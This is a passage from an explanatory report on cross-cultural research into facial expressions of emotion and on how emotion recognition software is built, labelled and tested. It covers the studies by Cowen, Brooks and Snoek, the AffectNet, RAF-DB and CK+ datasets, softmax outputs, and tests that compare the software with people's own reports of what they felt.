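A separate network classified the social context of each video from its title, description and images. It distinguished 653 contexts, such as weddings and weightlifting, in three million videos filmed with mobile phones. Because the images included people's faces, the network might have recognised a practical joke partly from the laughter. The team therefore repeated the analysis on another three million videos with a network that used only the text. The results were similar but slightly weaker, which Cowen had expected because text is a less accurate guide to context.

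For each region, the researchers calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each context. Faces labelled "awe" appeared more often in videos of fireworks, and faces labelled "triumph" in videos of sport. They then compared the regions' patterns of association and found that they were about 70 per cent the same. Neighbouring regions tended to be more alike, so Africa's pattern was closer to the Middle East's than to India's. All 16 expressions had distinct associations that held across the world.

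In the University of California's press release, Anwar wrote that people from different cultures share about 70 per cent of the facial expressions they use in response to different situations. The figure measures how similar the regional patterns are, not how often people make each face. If, hypothetically, the awe face appeared in 3 per cent of firework videos and 1 per cent of other videos in every region, the regions would agree perfectly about awe, although 97 of every 100 firework videos would not show it. High agreement between regions is therefore compatible with the weak reliability that production studies find.

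The team also did not know what the people in the videos felt. Keltner said in the press release that the results support Darwin's view that "expressing emotion in our faces is universal among humans". Cowen was more careful, telling Scientific American that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". Sports fans may look triumphant because they are happy or because their friends are watching, so the behavioural ecology view could also explain the result.

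Barrett objected that the raters all came from one culture and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". This is a good reason to doubt the names of the 16 expressions, but it does not explain why the regions were so alike. If people in Brazil and Indonesia made unrelated faces when watching fireworks, a network applying the same rules to both would be unlikely to label both "awe".

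The raters' background could still have exaggerated the similarity. If people in one region make a face that the Indian raters had no label for, the network's output could not reflect that difference. Cowen and Prasad report that the network worked equally well for all the demographic groups in a set of 1,500 images. But those images had similar labels, so this test would have missed any bias the two sets of labels shared.

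The study also cannot show whether people inherit these expressions or learn them, since people who upload videos have probably watched many videos of others. It is good evidence that some facial movements occur in similar situations across much of the world with internet access, which is more than earlier production studies had established.

### Asking the people in front of the camera

In a later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) did ask people what they felt. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos of births, accidents, landscapes and practical jokes. After each video, the participants chose from 34 emotions and rated how strongly they had felt them. Most lived in North America, Europe or Japan, though the Japanese survey had only 61 participants.

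When the researchers averaged the reactions to each video, facial expressions were good predictors of the average reported feeling, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. The expressions carried information about at least 12 distinct kinds of feeling. But predictions from one person's reaction were only modestly accurate, because people reacted very differently to the same video. A single participant's expression captured 14.5 per cent of the variation in their country's average expression in the United States and 3.1 per cent in Japan.

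Averaging removes most of these personal differences, which is useful for finding out whether a film amuses audiences, but software that judges a job applicant has only one face to work with. The team also told participants to "use your face expressively" and to help others understand their feelings, because people in a trial run had said they held back their reactions. The recordings are therefore partly performances, and they probably make the link between face and feeling look stronger than it is in everyday life.

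### Copying a face and naming it

Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, tried to fix two weaknesses of the video study. They used labels from six countries instead of one and prevented the network from using a person's age, sex or ethnicity as a clue. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, worked at Hume AI, a company that develops software for measuring emotional expression.

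The team showed 4,659 photographs of faces to 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Participants photographed themselves copying each expression and used 48 terms for emotions and mental states to rate what they thought the person in the picture was feeling. Another 7,957 people rated copies made in their own country. The team then trained a network to predict, from the copies alone, the average ratings for the original photograph in each country. Since a random group of people had copied each photograph, the network could not improve its predictions by learning what the original person looked like.

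The network had 288 outputs, one for each term in each country. Words that were translations of one another mostly went with the same facial movements, even though the network had no information about which words were translations and could have matched "anger" in one country to the same face as "sadness" in another. The researchers found 28 patterns of facial movement with a reliable meaning in at least one country, and judged 21 of them to be largely universal. Of these, twelve had directly equivalent names in all six countries, and four had very close ones. The other five had consistent meanings but did not reach statistical significance in Ethiopia, where the sample was smallest.

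Some meanings differed between countries. A face that people in three countries associated with awkwardness suggested determination in Ethiopia and craving in Venezuela. Overall, the meanings were 63 per cent the same across the six countries. Brooks and colleagues attribute the rest to cultural differences, imperfect translation and sampling error, whose effects they could not separate.

Brooks and colleagues studied recognition, meaning what faces convey to others. Choosing an answer by elimination is much harder with a list of 48 terms than with a list of six, but participants still had to pick at least one term. Many participants came from online platforms for paid tasks, and those in three of the six countries answered in English. The study greatly extends the evidence that people in large, connected societies interpret many facial expressions similarly. It does not conflict with the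 results from the more isolated Himba and Hadza.

### Turning prototypes into predictions

Many proposed prototypes are only lists of action units, so it is hard to measure how accurate they are. In *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions*, Snoek, Jack and colleagues (2023) turned seven sets of prototypes into models that predict how people will label a face. The sets ranged from Darwin's to one published by Keltner and others in 2019. The faces were computer animations of random combinations of action units. Sixty Western and 60 East Asian participants each judged 2,400 animations, choosing one of the six classic emotions or "do not know".

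Each model compares the animation with its prototype for every emotion. If all the movements are at full strength, the comparison is

similarity = units in both / √(units in the face × units in the prototype)

For example, suppose a face has raised lip corners, a raised chin and parted lips (action units 12+17+25). Darwin's prototype for happiness is 6+12. The two share one unit, 12, so their similarity is 1/√(3 × 2), or about 0.41. Darwin's prototype for anger shares no unit with this face, so it scores zero. The model converts the six scores into probabilities, and happiness is the most likely.

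Snoek and colleagues measured success on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For anger, the score is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of anger to a face a participant called angry than to one the participant did not. Scores averaged 0.68 across models and emotions, with fear lowest at 0.57 and surprise highest at 0.76. Keltner's prototypes averaged 0.66. The best set, at 0.74, came from earlier work by Jack's team and was itself based on observers' judgements, which may have given it an advantage.

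No model that looks only at facial movement could have scored 1, because participants sometimes gave different labels to the same movements. The researchers estimated the highest possible score at 0.88. The prototypes therefore capture part of what people look for in a face but miss a good deal that other combinations of action units might explain.

The models also predicted Western answers better than East Asian ones for disgust, fear and surprise, but East Asian answers better for happiness. To find out why, the researchers removed one action unit at a time and checked whether the predictions got better or worse. They then built separate Western and East Asian versions, adding the units that helped and removing those that hurt. On new participants and new animations, these versions predicted most emotions better, and the differences between the two cultures were no longer statistically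 significant. This supports the middle position that cultures share much of an expression but add local "accents". The study tested only what observers see in animated faces, some of which show expressions that real people may never make.

### Classifiers that inherit their categories

Studies that train a program on emotion labels are limited because the program, called a supervised classifier, can assign only the categories it was given. More data will not solve this problem. In 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa as 83 per cent happy, 9 per cent disgusted, 6 per cent fearful and 2 per cent angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). The figures add up to 100, which leaves no room for an expression outside the program's list.

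A classifier can beat chance even when its categories have no natural boundaries. For example, a program trained on temperature records could guess the month much better than chance, although the weather does not change sharply when one month ends and the next begins. Similarly, a program that tells "angry" faces from "sad" ones shows that the labels carry some information, but not that anger and sadness are separate biological types. *Labels and Emotions* makes the related historical argument that the psychology of expression suited machine learning so well because both relied on facial images and emotion labels.

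One way to check is to let a computer group the data without any labels. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020) did this with three datasets, none of which involved faces. The first came from brain scans of people imagining happy, sad and frightening scenes. The second came from heart monitors that people wore in daily life while reporting their emotions in their own words. The third contained film clip ratings that Cowen and Keltner had collected on scales such as pleasantness, arousal and safety.

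| Data | Accuracy of the trained classifier | Accuracy expected by chance | Groups found without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, three emotions | 46% | 33% | One to three per person, with the emotions mixed |
| Heart measurements, each person's three most common emotion words | 47% | Lower, judging by tests with shuffled labels | A different number for each person, with the emotions mixed |
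| Ratings of film clips, nine emotions | 47% | 11% | Three, with the emotions mixed |

The classifier beat chance in every case, but the groups the computer found by itself did not match the emotions. For eight of the 16 people who had brain scans, it put all of a person's scans in one group.

Azari and colleagues accept that the emotion categories might be real and the measurements too noisy or incomplete to reveal them. To test their method, they ran it on artificial brain data with clear categories, which it detected better than chance even when the data were very noisy. That makes a complete failure of the method less likely. But real emotion categories could be less distinct than the artificial ones, and the researchers ran this check only for the brain scans. The groups found without labels also depend on what researchers measure. A computer that sorts photographs of faces by their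 pixels may group them by lighting or skin colour, and those groups would provide no evidence about emotion.

Barrett, one of Azari's co-authors, and other colleagues extended the argument in a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They reviewed machine-learning studies by basic emotion theorists and constructionists. According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, they concluded that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples researchers had given them, so the dispute remained open.

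The conclusion also applies to Barrett's own side of the dispute, in which she is a leading figure. Le Mau's team, which included her, favoured the constructionist prediction when it chose the grouping of actors' photographs with the most similar faces.

The conclusion applies well to a classifier that learns from posed scowls labelled "anger" and then recognises other posed scowls. It applies less well to the six million videos, because the researchers compared the expression labels with the topic of each video, which the raters had not supplied. The raters' choice of words could not by itself have made the same facial pattern appear at sporting events in 12 regions. Still, Brooks and colleagues, who included Cowen and Keltner, concede that many outputs of such earlier networks reflected the raters' perceptual biases and had to be discarded.

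### The reply from many categories

Cowen and Keltner respond that the old dispute has considered too few emotions. In the 2024 webcam study, they and their colleagues write that the six classic emotions capture less than a third of the variation in how people respond to emotional events and expressions. A study that tests only six prototypes will therefore find weak links between faces and feelings, even if faces reveal a lot. Their alternative, semantic space theory, treats emotions as positions in a space with many dimensions. A face can lie anywhere between awe and fear, for example, and small changes in the face should produce small changes in its meaning.

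This avoids some of the objections to basic emotion theory, because it allows blends and does not require one face per emotion. Brooks and colleagues found that observers consistently read intermediate faces as mixtures, instead of splitting into two groups that each saw a different emotion. They also argue that small samples make emotion look simpler than it is, because only large ones have the statistical power to detect many dimensions. This would help explain why some psychologists see little in faces beyond pleasantness and arousal.

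Even a longer list of words limits what researchers can find. Participants chose from 28, 34 or 48 terms, so they could not express a shared meaning that none of those terms covered. The number of dimensions also depends on the analysis. Cowen and Keltner found 24 to 26 categories of feeling in their ratings of film clips. When Azari's team reanalysed the ratings, one standard method suggested five dimensions and another could not reduce the 34 emotion words to a smaller set. These results make any exact count of emotions doubtful, but they do not undermine the simpler finding that people in different countries often describe the same clip or face in similar ways.

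### A test that could separate the theories

Barrett and her co-authors propose analyzing the same varied data under different theories, with voice, words and context included. For facial expressions, this would mean filming people in ordinary situations in many societies, including small-scale ones, without asking them to be expressive. Researchers would record what each person felt, who else was present and what the person was trying to do. They would code facial movements as action units, keeping emotion words out of the measurements. Each camp would commit to its predictions before seeing the results.

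Basic emotion theory predicts that a model trained to infer reported anger from faces in some societies will also work in a society absent from its training data. To test the revised version of the theory, the model should also use posture and voice. Constructionism predicts that a model using only faces will do poorly in the new society, but much better with information about the person and the situation. On the behavioural ecology view, the audience and the person's aims should predict facial movement better than reported feeling does. Semantic space theory predicts that the model will work in new societies only if it uses many graded kinds of feeling instead of six separate ones.

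Nearly everyone now expects context to make some difference, so the size of each effect matters. The camps would have to agree beforehand on how large a drop in accuracy in a new society would count against universal expressions. They would also need to estimate the highest accuracy a model could reach, as Snoek and colleagues did, because people do not always report the same feeling in the same words, and no model can predict that inconsistency.

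Even then, some constructionists might not accept a common test. *The theory of constructed emotion* calls its theory and a rival "intrinsically irreconcilable" and says they require different methods of evaluation. That may be true when the question is what an emotion is, since the theories define it differently. It is less convincing when the question is whether people in a new society scowl when they say they are angry, because researchers can answer that without agreeing on what anger is.

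## How emotion recognition software is built and what it assumes

Developers of emotion recognition software have not waited for psychologists to settle the dispute. Many of them built their programs around Ekman's categories.

### From Ekman's laboratory to talking tutors

Ekman had his own reasons to want FACS coding automated. In 1992 he estimated that coding one minute of facial movement took an hour, after about 100 hours of training. That year he and several computer scientists reported to the US National Science Foundation on how computers might do the work. According to *Labels and Emotions*, they described a neural network that takes a photograph as 900 grey values, classifies it and is adjusted after each error. Their example network distinguished men from women, but the same method could learn action units or emotions. They lacked a large collection of labelled faces.

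One participant, Alex Pentland, had supervised Rosalind Picard's doctorate. Picard is widely credited with founding affective computing, the study of machines that recognise, interpret or simulate emotion. In 2009 she co-founded Affectiva, which measured how viewers' faces responded to advertisements. An early dataset from Affectiva and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology contained 242 webcam videos of people watching Super Bowl commercials. The company later advertised a collection of more than five million faces from 75 countries, according to Zijderveld's *The World's Largest Emotion Database*. Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of driver-monitoring systems, bought Affectiva in 2021.

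Newer products often analyze the voice as well as the face. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, exhibitors presented a ring that monitors emotional health and a tutoring program that adjusts its wording and pace to the student's mood. 第一财经's *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a Chinese business news report on the event, adds that noise in the hall made the results less stable and that emotion data are hard to label well at scale.

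### From a photograph to a claim about people

In *Event-Level Emotion Recognition in the Wild Using Deep Facial Expression Analysis*, Semerikov and Shamoi (2026) tried to estimate the mood of a climbing festival from 1,658 photographs. Their system follows the usual steps, each of which depends on an assumption about faces.

The program first looks for faces. It mainly missed faces that were very small, turned away or largely covered, and the researchers left out photographs in which it found no faces. This step assumes that the faces it finds are representative, which is doubtful when climbers on a wall have their backs to the camera. The bowlers in Kraut and Johnston's study smiled mostly when they faced their friends, so a camera beside the friends would have recorded more smiles than one behind the pins.

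The software then aligns the face. Many programs locate landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and then rotate and resize the face to fit a template. Some also correct the lighting, a step that *Facial Expression Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) includes in the standard procedure. Alignment makes faces comparable, but it assumes that whatever it removes is irrelevant. Cropping removes the body, which observers needed to tell winning tennis players from losing ones. Straightening the head removes its tilt, but in the 2019 list of prototypes, amusement differs from happiness only by a head movement.

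The program then turns the face into numbers, for example by detecting action units. Lucey, Cohn and colleagues (2010), in *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)*, tracked 68 points on each face and trained a separate detector for each of 17 units. They subtracted the positions of the points on the person's neutral face, which helps keep naturally low brows from counting as a scowl. A program that receives only a single photograph can't make this correction.

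Many newer systems skip action units and use a neural network that learns which pixel patterns go with each label. Developers then don't have to specify a prototype for anger, but the network may also learn to rely on lighting or the person's age if these happen to correlate with the labels. Both approaches assume that emotion shows in the face. If that link is as weak as production studies suggest, measuring the face more precisely will not strengthen it.

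The next step is to score each emotion on the program's list. A formula called softmax usually turns the scores into percentages:

share of one emotion = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) for every emotion on the list

Suppose a program with three categories scores a face 2.0 for happy, 1.0 for neutral and 0.5 for sad. Raising the constant e (about 2.718) to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76. Dividing each by the total gives 63 per cent for happy, 23 per cent for neutral and 14 per cent for sad.

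Suppose another face fits all three categories much worse, so that every score is 5 lower: −3.0, −4.0 and −4.5. Each power of e is then about 148 times smaller, but so is their total, and the percentages are again 63, 23 and 14. The percentages depend only on the differences between the scores, so they cannot show that none of the categories fits. If the detector mistakes a patch of rock for a face, the software still gives each category a percentage. Ekman's participants could not answer "none of these" either when they chose from a standard word list.

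A "neutral" or "other" category helps only partly, because the program still weighs it against the other categories and must be trained on examples of it. At the climbing festival, the average for neutral was between 50 and 58 per cent. Semerikov and Shamoi explain that the program tends to choose neutral when it is uncertain, so the average reflects both calm faces and faces that were hard to classify.

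They then averaged the percentages over all the faces in each of four rounds of climbing. Programs that analyse video can average over seconds or minutes in the same way. This reduces random errors, but not errors that the program makes every time. If it mistakes effort for sadness, averaging a thousand photographs of straining climbers will still overstate their sadness. An average of 16 per cent sad is ambiguous, since it could come from a few very sad faces or many slightly sad ones. Averaging also assumes that the emotion is fairly steady. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (Larsen, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that a program's leading emotion often changed in the middle of a single utterance.

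In the last step, someone interprets the numbers as a statement about people. Semerikov and Shamoi described the festival's atmosphere as neutral and mildly positive, although sadness averaged 15 to 17 per cent in each round and happiness only 2 to 9 per cent. They suggested that the low average for fear, less than 1 per cent, could encourage nervous beginners. But a frightened climber may look concentrated, and the researchers had no independent record of the mood to check their results against.

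Software that labels someone "engaged" or "stressed" goes beyond the usual seven categories (the classic six emotions and neutral). A developer can combine other scores by some rule, or train the program on new labels from people who judged whether students looked engaged. Either way, the developer assumes that engagement has a recognisable look. If it doesn't, the program may label a student who frowns at a hard problem as disengaged and one who smiles at the screen while daydreaming as engaged.

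### Where the labels come from

What a program labels as anger depends on its training examples. The CK+ dataset consists of expressions that people posed in a laboratory. Three other widely used datasets came from the web: FER2013 (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013, *Challenges in Representation Learning*), AffectNet (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017, *AffectNet*) and RAF-DB (Li, Deng and Du, 2017, *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*).

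| Dataset | Size | Source of the emotion label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK+ | 593 sequences of 123 adults, of which 327 have an emotion label | FACS rules and a check by eye | Kappa of 0.82 for action units (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
| FER2013 | 35,887 images | The search word, after people removed errors | People gave the recorded label about 65% of the time |
| AffectNet | About 450,000 labelled images | Usually one of 12 trained annotators | Two annotators agreed on 60.7% of 36,000 images |
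| RAF-DB | 29,672 images | About 40 annotators per image | Cronbach's alpha of 0.966 |

For CK+, an experimenter told people which facial movements to make. In the original version, released in 2000, the emotion labels recorded what the experimenter had requested, even if the person did something else. Lucey and colleagues replaced these labels by comparing each face with FACS rules for the prototypical expression of each emotion, then judging whether the face resembled that emotion. A face could count as angry only if the lips were both tightened and pressed together (action units 23 and 24). Software trained on CK+ therefore learns these prototypes, because faces that did not fit them received no emotion label.

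CK+ also includes 122 smiles that people made spontaneously between tasks. Groups of 10 to 17 judges decided whether each smile looked amused, polite, embarrassed, nervous or something else. Only 54 met the researchers' standard for agreement, which required at least half the judges to choose one type and no more than a quarter to choose another.

The web datasets have more varied faces, but their creators found the pictures by searching for emotion words. For FER2013, they used 184 words such as "blissful" and "enraged", combined with terms for age, gender or ethnicity. The search word determined the label, and people then removed images that seemed wrong.

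Mollahosseini and colleagues built AffectNet by searching for pictures with 1,250 phrases in six languages and having annotators label the results. Only 4 per cent of the pictures found with fear words were labelled as fear, while 29 per cent were labelled happy. Of those found with anger words, 12 per cent were labelled angry and 30 per cent happy. The researchers think this is because people mostly publish cheerful pictures. A search word is therefore a poor guide to the expression on the face it finds.

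When one AffectNet annotator labelled a face happy, a second annotator agreed 80 per cent of the time. For fear the figure was 61 per cent, and the most common alternative was surprise. Annotators could also choose "none", but the second agreed with that choice only about 10 per cent of the time. When two annotators disagreed about an image in the test set, the researchers used the label that matched the emotion in the search phrase used to find the image. If neither matched, they picked one of the two at random.

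In *Label quality in AffectNet*, Kim and Wallraven (2021) asked 13 people to relabel 800 images from the AffectNet dataset. Only 17 per cent of the new labels matched the originals, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from choosing at random among eight options. The 13 people chose "neutral" and "happy" much more often than the original annotators had. Because Kim and Wallraven deliberately selected confusing images, the result shows how arbitrary the labels are in hard cases and doesn't measure the dataset's overall quality.

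One remedy is to ask more people. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, had ten people label each FER2013 image again. The result from three of the ten matched the full group's majority for 46 per cent of images, and the result from seven matched it for more than 80 per cent. RAF-DB has about 40 answers per image, which explains much of its high score in the table, because Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how stable a combined rating is, rises with the number of raters. Forty raters can reach an alpha of 0.966 even if the average correlation between any two of them is about 0.4.

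The datasets also differ in what they count as the same emotion. Li and colleagues found a much wider range of action units in RAF-DB than in CK+. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) found that programs did worse on datasets they had not been trained on, and concluded that the average face for an emotion varies between datasets. Fear is also rare in RAF-DB, making up only about 2 per cent of the faces with a single label. Semerikov and Shamoi's program, which found almost no fear among the climbers, had been trained on these faces and so had few examples of fear to learn from.

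### Felt and perceived emotion

The annotators of the web images did not know what the people in them felt. At most they saw the whole photograph, without knowing what had happened before it or what anyone was saying. *RAF-AU Database* (2020) acknowledges that the emotional state of people in downloaded images is unknown and that researchers cannot simply infer it from action units. The labels therefore record the emotion the annotators perceived. A program that reproduced these labels perfectly would repeat the annotators' mistakes, and would presumably label Serena Williams as terrified in the cropped photograph of her victory.

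In defining their field, Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026) also separate recognising a displayed expression from inferring a hidden state, such as felt emotion, pain or engagement. They say in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* that inferring a hidden state typically requires other signals and context. Products that claim to detect what someone feels must make this kind of inference, but their developers may have trained them on labels suited only to recognising displayed expressions.

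EmoNet-Face-HQ is a benchmark of 2,500 AI-generated portraits that four psychology experts rated for 40 emotions. The people in the portraits don't exist, so they felt nothing, but a program can still earn a high score by agreeing with the experts. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on the benchmark, states that the ratings record how observers perceive an expression.

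Some datasets include people's own reports of how they felt, but they tend to be small. In one that Mollahosseini and colleagues describe, 32 people rated their reactions to music videos; in another, 46 people reported how they felt before and after working together by video call. These reports are no more reliable than those in production studies, but they at least come from the person whose expressions were recorded.

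For some products, such as software that finds smiling pictures in a photo library, only perceived emotion matters, so matching onlookers' judgments is enough. Labels based on those judgments give an employer much weaker grounds for believing that a worker is stressed.

### Other ways to label and report

Larsen and colleagues argue that single emotion labels leave out too much and that developers should use continuous scales. The usual scales are valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. In *Deep Affect Prediction in-the-wild* (2018), eight people rated faces in videos on both scales from −1 to +1. Scales can represent mild feelings, and people agree well on valence. When Kim and Wallraven's participants relabelled the AffectNet images, the average correlation between participants was 0.87 for valence, compared with 0.55 for emotion categories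 and 0.47 for arousal.

The valence (pleasantness) and arousal (agitation) scales separate anger and fear poorly, because both are unpleasant and agitated. Ratings on these scales are also not always independent of the emotion categories. AffectNet's software warned annotators if, for example, they labeled a face happy and then placed it outside a preset range of valence and arousal. Like the category labels, the ratings are other people's impressions.

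A longer list of emotions lets annotators make finer distinctions, but they agree less. Agreement among the EmoNet-Face-HQ experts was 0.47 for the five emotions they agreed on most and 0.16 for the other 35, on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Their ratings of interest agreed no better than chance. Some of these emotions may not be visible in a still image of a face.

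Another option is to keep the annotators' disagreement instead of taking a majority vote. *DFEW* (2020), a dataset of 16,372 film clips, stores the answers of ten annotators for each clip. Barsoum and colleagues trained a program on such distributions by minimising

loss = −sum of (share of annotators × log of the program's share)

over all the emotions. If six of ten people see fear and four see surprise, the loss is smallest when the program answers 60 per cent fear and 40 per cent surprise. This made it slightly more accurate than training on the majority answer. But 60 per cent fear then means that six in ten onlookers would say "fear". It does not mean that there is a 60 per cent chance that the person is afraid, although a customer could easily read it that way.

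A program can also avoid assuming that facial movements show emotion by reporting only action units. *EmotioNet* describes a program that automatically labelled a million web images with action units. Mollahosseini and colleagues explain that the units then determined emotion labels, so a face with units 1, 2, 12 and 25 was labelled "happily surprised". Buyers who want to know about stress are likely to want a similar translation, which brings the assumption back.

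Adding voice and words gives a program more evidence, but the evidence may conflict. Larsen and colleagues ran the same recorded utterances through three ready-made programs, one each for the face, the voice and the transcript. The three results matched for only 4 per cent of the utterances and all differed for 54 per cent. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the programs themselves, since the voice program had no category for disgust. A developer who wants to combine the programs has to decide which one to trust, and can't check that choice without knowing what the speaker felt. Information about the situation could help more, if constructionists are right, but a camera can't show that someone has just won a match or had bad news from home.

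### Models without a dedicated emotion classifier

Vision-language models can classify emotions without special training. The developer supplies a picture and a question in ordinary words, and the model answers in text. In *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026), two such models classified emotions in video from sixteen evenly spaced frames, without sound. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) tests four models with three prompts. A developer can now build a program that judges students' engagement without collecting any labelled faces. The models' associations between faces and emotions presumably come from their training images and text, which include many scowls described as angry.

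The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. One prompt for EmoNet-Face-HQ required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected three had to make up the other 22. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts no better than chance on the five most reliable emotions when given this prompt. Its agreement score was 0.43 with another prompt, which gave examples and set no number. That is close to the experts' agreement with one another.

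Hallmen and colleagues asked eleven smaller models a separate question about each emotion ("Does this face express anger?") and recorded the probability each model gave to "yes". On the same five emotions, the models averaged 0.55, which matched a program trained specifically for the task. They agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did. On real photographs of posed expressions, however, the method improved results only slightly, and not for every model.

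Separate questions also avoid the softmax problem, because a model can answer "no" to every emotion. But the probabilities are hard to interpret. Three of the four experts saw elation in one portrait, but a model gave "yes" a probability of only 1.1 per cent. That was still higher than the probability it gave for 84 per cent of the portraits. A product that reported elation only above 50 per cent would have missed it. To choose a better threshold, the developer would need people to rate a sample of faces, so the product would again depend on what observers see.

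## Tests of accuracy and bias

A developer who advertises a program as 90 per cent accurate usually means that its answers matched annotators' labels on 90 per cent of test pictures from the same collection as its training examples. The program might do much worse on pictures from other sources. Even if it matched annotators' labels on pictures from every source, the labels might not match what the people in them felt, which is what an employer or a police force wants to know.

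### From familiar pictures to new ones

Jamróz and colleagues trained three neural networks, POSTER++, DAN and DMUE, whose developers had each reported state-of-the-art results. They trained each network separately on AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW, a collection of 91,793 web images, and then tested every version on all three datasets. The table shows the accuracy of POSTER++, the best of the three networks.

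| Training images | Tested on AffectNet (%) | Tested on RAF-DB (%) | Tested on ExpW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67 | 75 | 54 |
| RAF-DB | 49 | 92 | 52 |
| ExpW | 42 | 77 | 73 |

Jamróz and colleagues write that any change of dataset lowers performance, but their figures show exceptions. The version trained on AffectNet scored higher on RAF-DB than on AffectNet, probably because RAF-DB's faces are easier to label. It is fairer to compare versions tested on the same dataset. On RAF-DB, the version trained there scored 92 per cent, and the two trained on other datasets scored 75 and 77. In all 18 such comparisons in the study, the version trained elsewhere was less accurate, by 17 percentage points on average and by 26 in the worst case. Images from a customer's own camera are in effect another new dataset, so a score of 92 per cent on RAF-DB is a poor guide to how the program will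 do on them.

Accuracy can also hide failures on rare emotions. For each emotion, researchers can calculate an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the program's "fear" answers that match the label) with recall (the share of fear faces it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaging F1 over the emotions gives rare ones the same weight as common ones. If a test set has 90 happy faces and 10 angry ones, a program that always answers "happy" is 90 per cent accurate. Its F1 is 0.95 for happiness and 0 for anger, an average of 0.47. On ExpW, where most faces are happy or neutral, POSTER++ had an accuracy of 73 per cent but an average F1 of only 0.50.

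Everyday expressions may be even harder to recognise. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, judged that 47 per cent of a sample from AffectNet and 35 per cent of one from RAF-DB were posed, although both datasets are supposed to show faces "in the wild". These figures are rough because the auditors sampled every emotion equally, though the datasets do not contain them in equal numbers, and counted smiles without raised cheeks as posed. But many of the pictures were plainly stock photographs or film stills, so a good score on these datasets partly reflects how well a system recognises acted expressions.

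In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition* (2020), Damien Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial products and a group of human observers on 937 videos, some posed and some spontaneous. The observers chose the expected emotion a little over 70 per cent of the time, and the products between 48 and 62 per cent. On posed faces, the two best products came close to the observers. All eight products did worse on spontaneous faces, though still better than chance. These products are now at least six years old, so the exact scores are out of date.

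### Asking the person

Fewer researchers compare the software's output with what the person reports feeling. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) write that most work on emotion recognition for social robots has used recorded datasets, simulations or passive observation. They had 20 people, aged 22 to 90, each hold two short conversations with a humanoid robot that tried to evoke a particular emotion. After each conversation, the participants said what they had felt, and the researchers compared their answers with the output of a program that had analysed their faces.

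The program was right in 5 of 21 conversations (23.8 per cent), where guessing among six emotions would give three or four (16.7 per cent), so the test gives no good evidence that it did better than chance. The calculation leaves out conversations after which people reported a state that the program had no category for, such as calmness or attention. The program labelled 25 of the 40 conversations as disgust or anger, while the participants mostly reported happiness, calmness or attention. It chose "disgust" for five of the eight conversations after which someone reported attention. Dragut and colleagues think that people look serious when they concentrate on talking to a machine.

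OpenAI's GPT-4 did better using only the words, matching 45 per cent of the reports while choosing from a longer list. It identified 12 of the 14 cases of happiness but only one of the eight cases of attention. Throughout the second round the robot was instructed to make people happy, so the cheerful transcripts may reflect those instructions as much as the person's mood.

van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, collected reports moment by moment. Their 32 participants sat in a moving simulator that reproduced a ride in an automated car, and turned a knob to show how comfortable they felt. Comfort fell when the car cornered and braked, and fell further when a pedestrian crossed in front of a car driving in the brisker of two styles. The software could analyse 24 of the participants' faces, and 15 of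 these showed no detectable reaction to the critical event. Eight of the other nine had a "happy" expression and four a "surprised" one. Fear was never the dominant emotion.

Discomfort in a simulator is milder than fear on a road, and some participants may have smiled because they found the braking funny. But a carmaker relying on the software would have concluded that passengers enjoyed the moments they rated least comfortable. A model using the car's motion and the passenger's skin conductance followed the ratings well, so the ratings were not just noise.

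Poor timing may explain part of the mismatch between faces and reported feelings in other studies. In *Saliency-guided Emotion Modeling* (2025), a few of 18 facial action units were closely related to how pleasant and aroused viewers said they felt, but faces and reports did not always agree. Viewers reported their feelings only once, at the end of each video, while their faces changed throughout.

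These are small studies of particular programs. Their results fit those of the larger webcam study by Cowen and others, in which facial expressions were a good predictor of an audience's average feelings but only a modest predictor of one person's.

### Vision-language models

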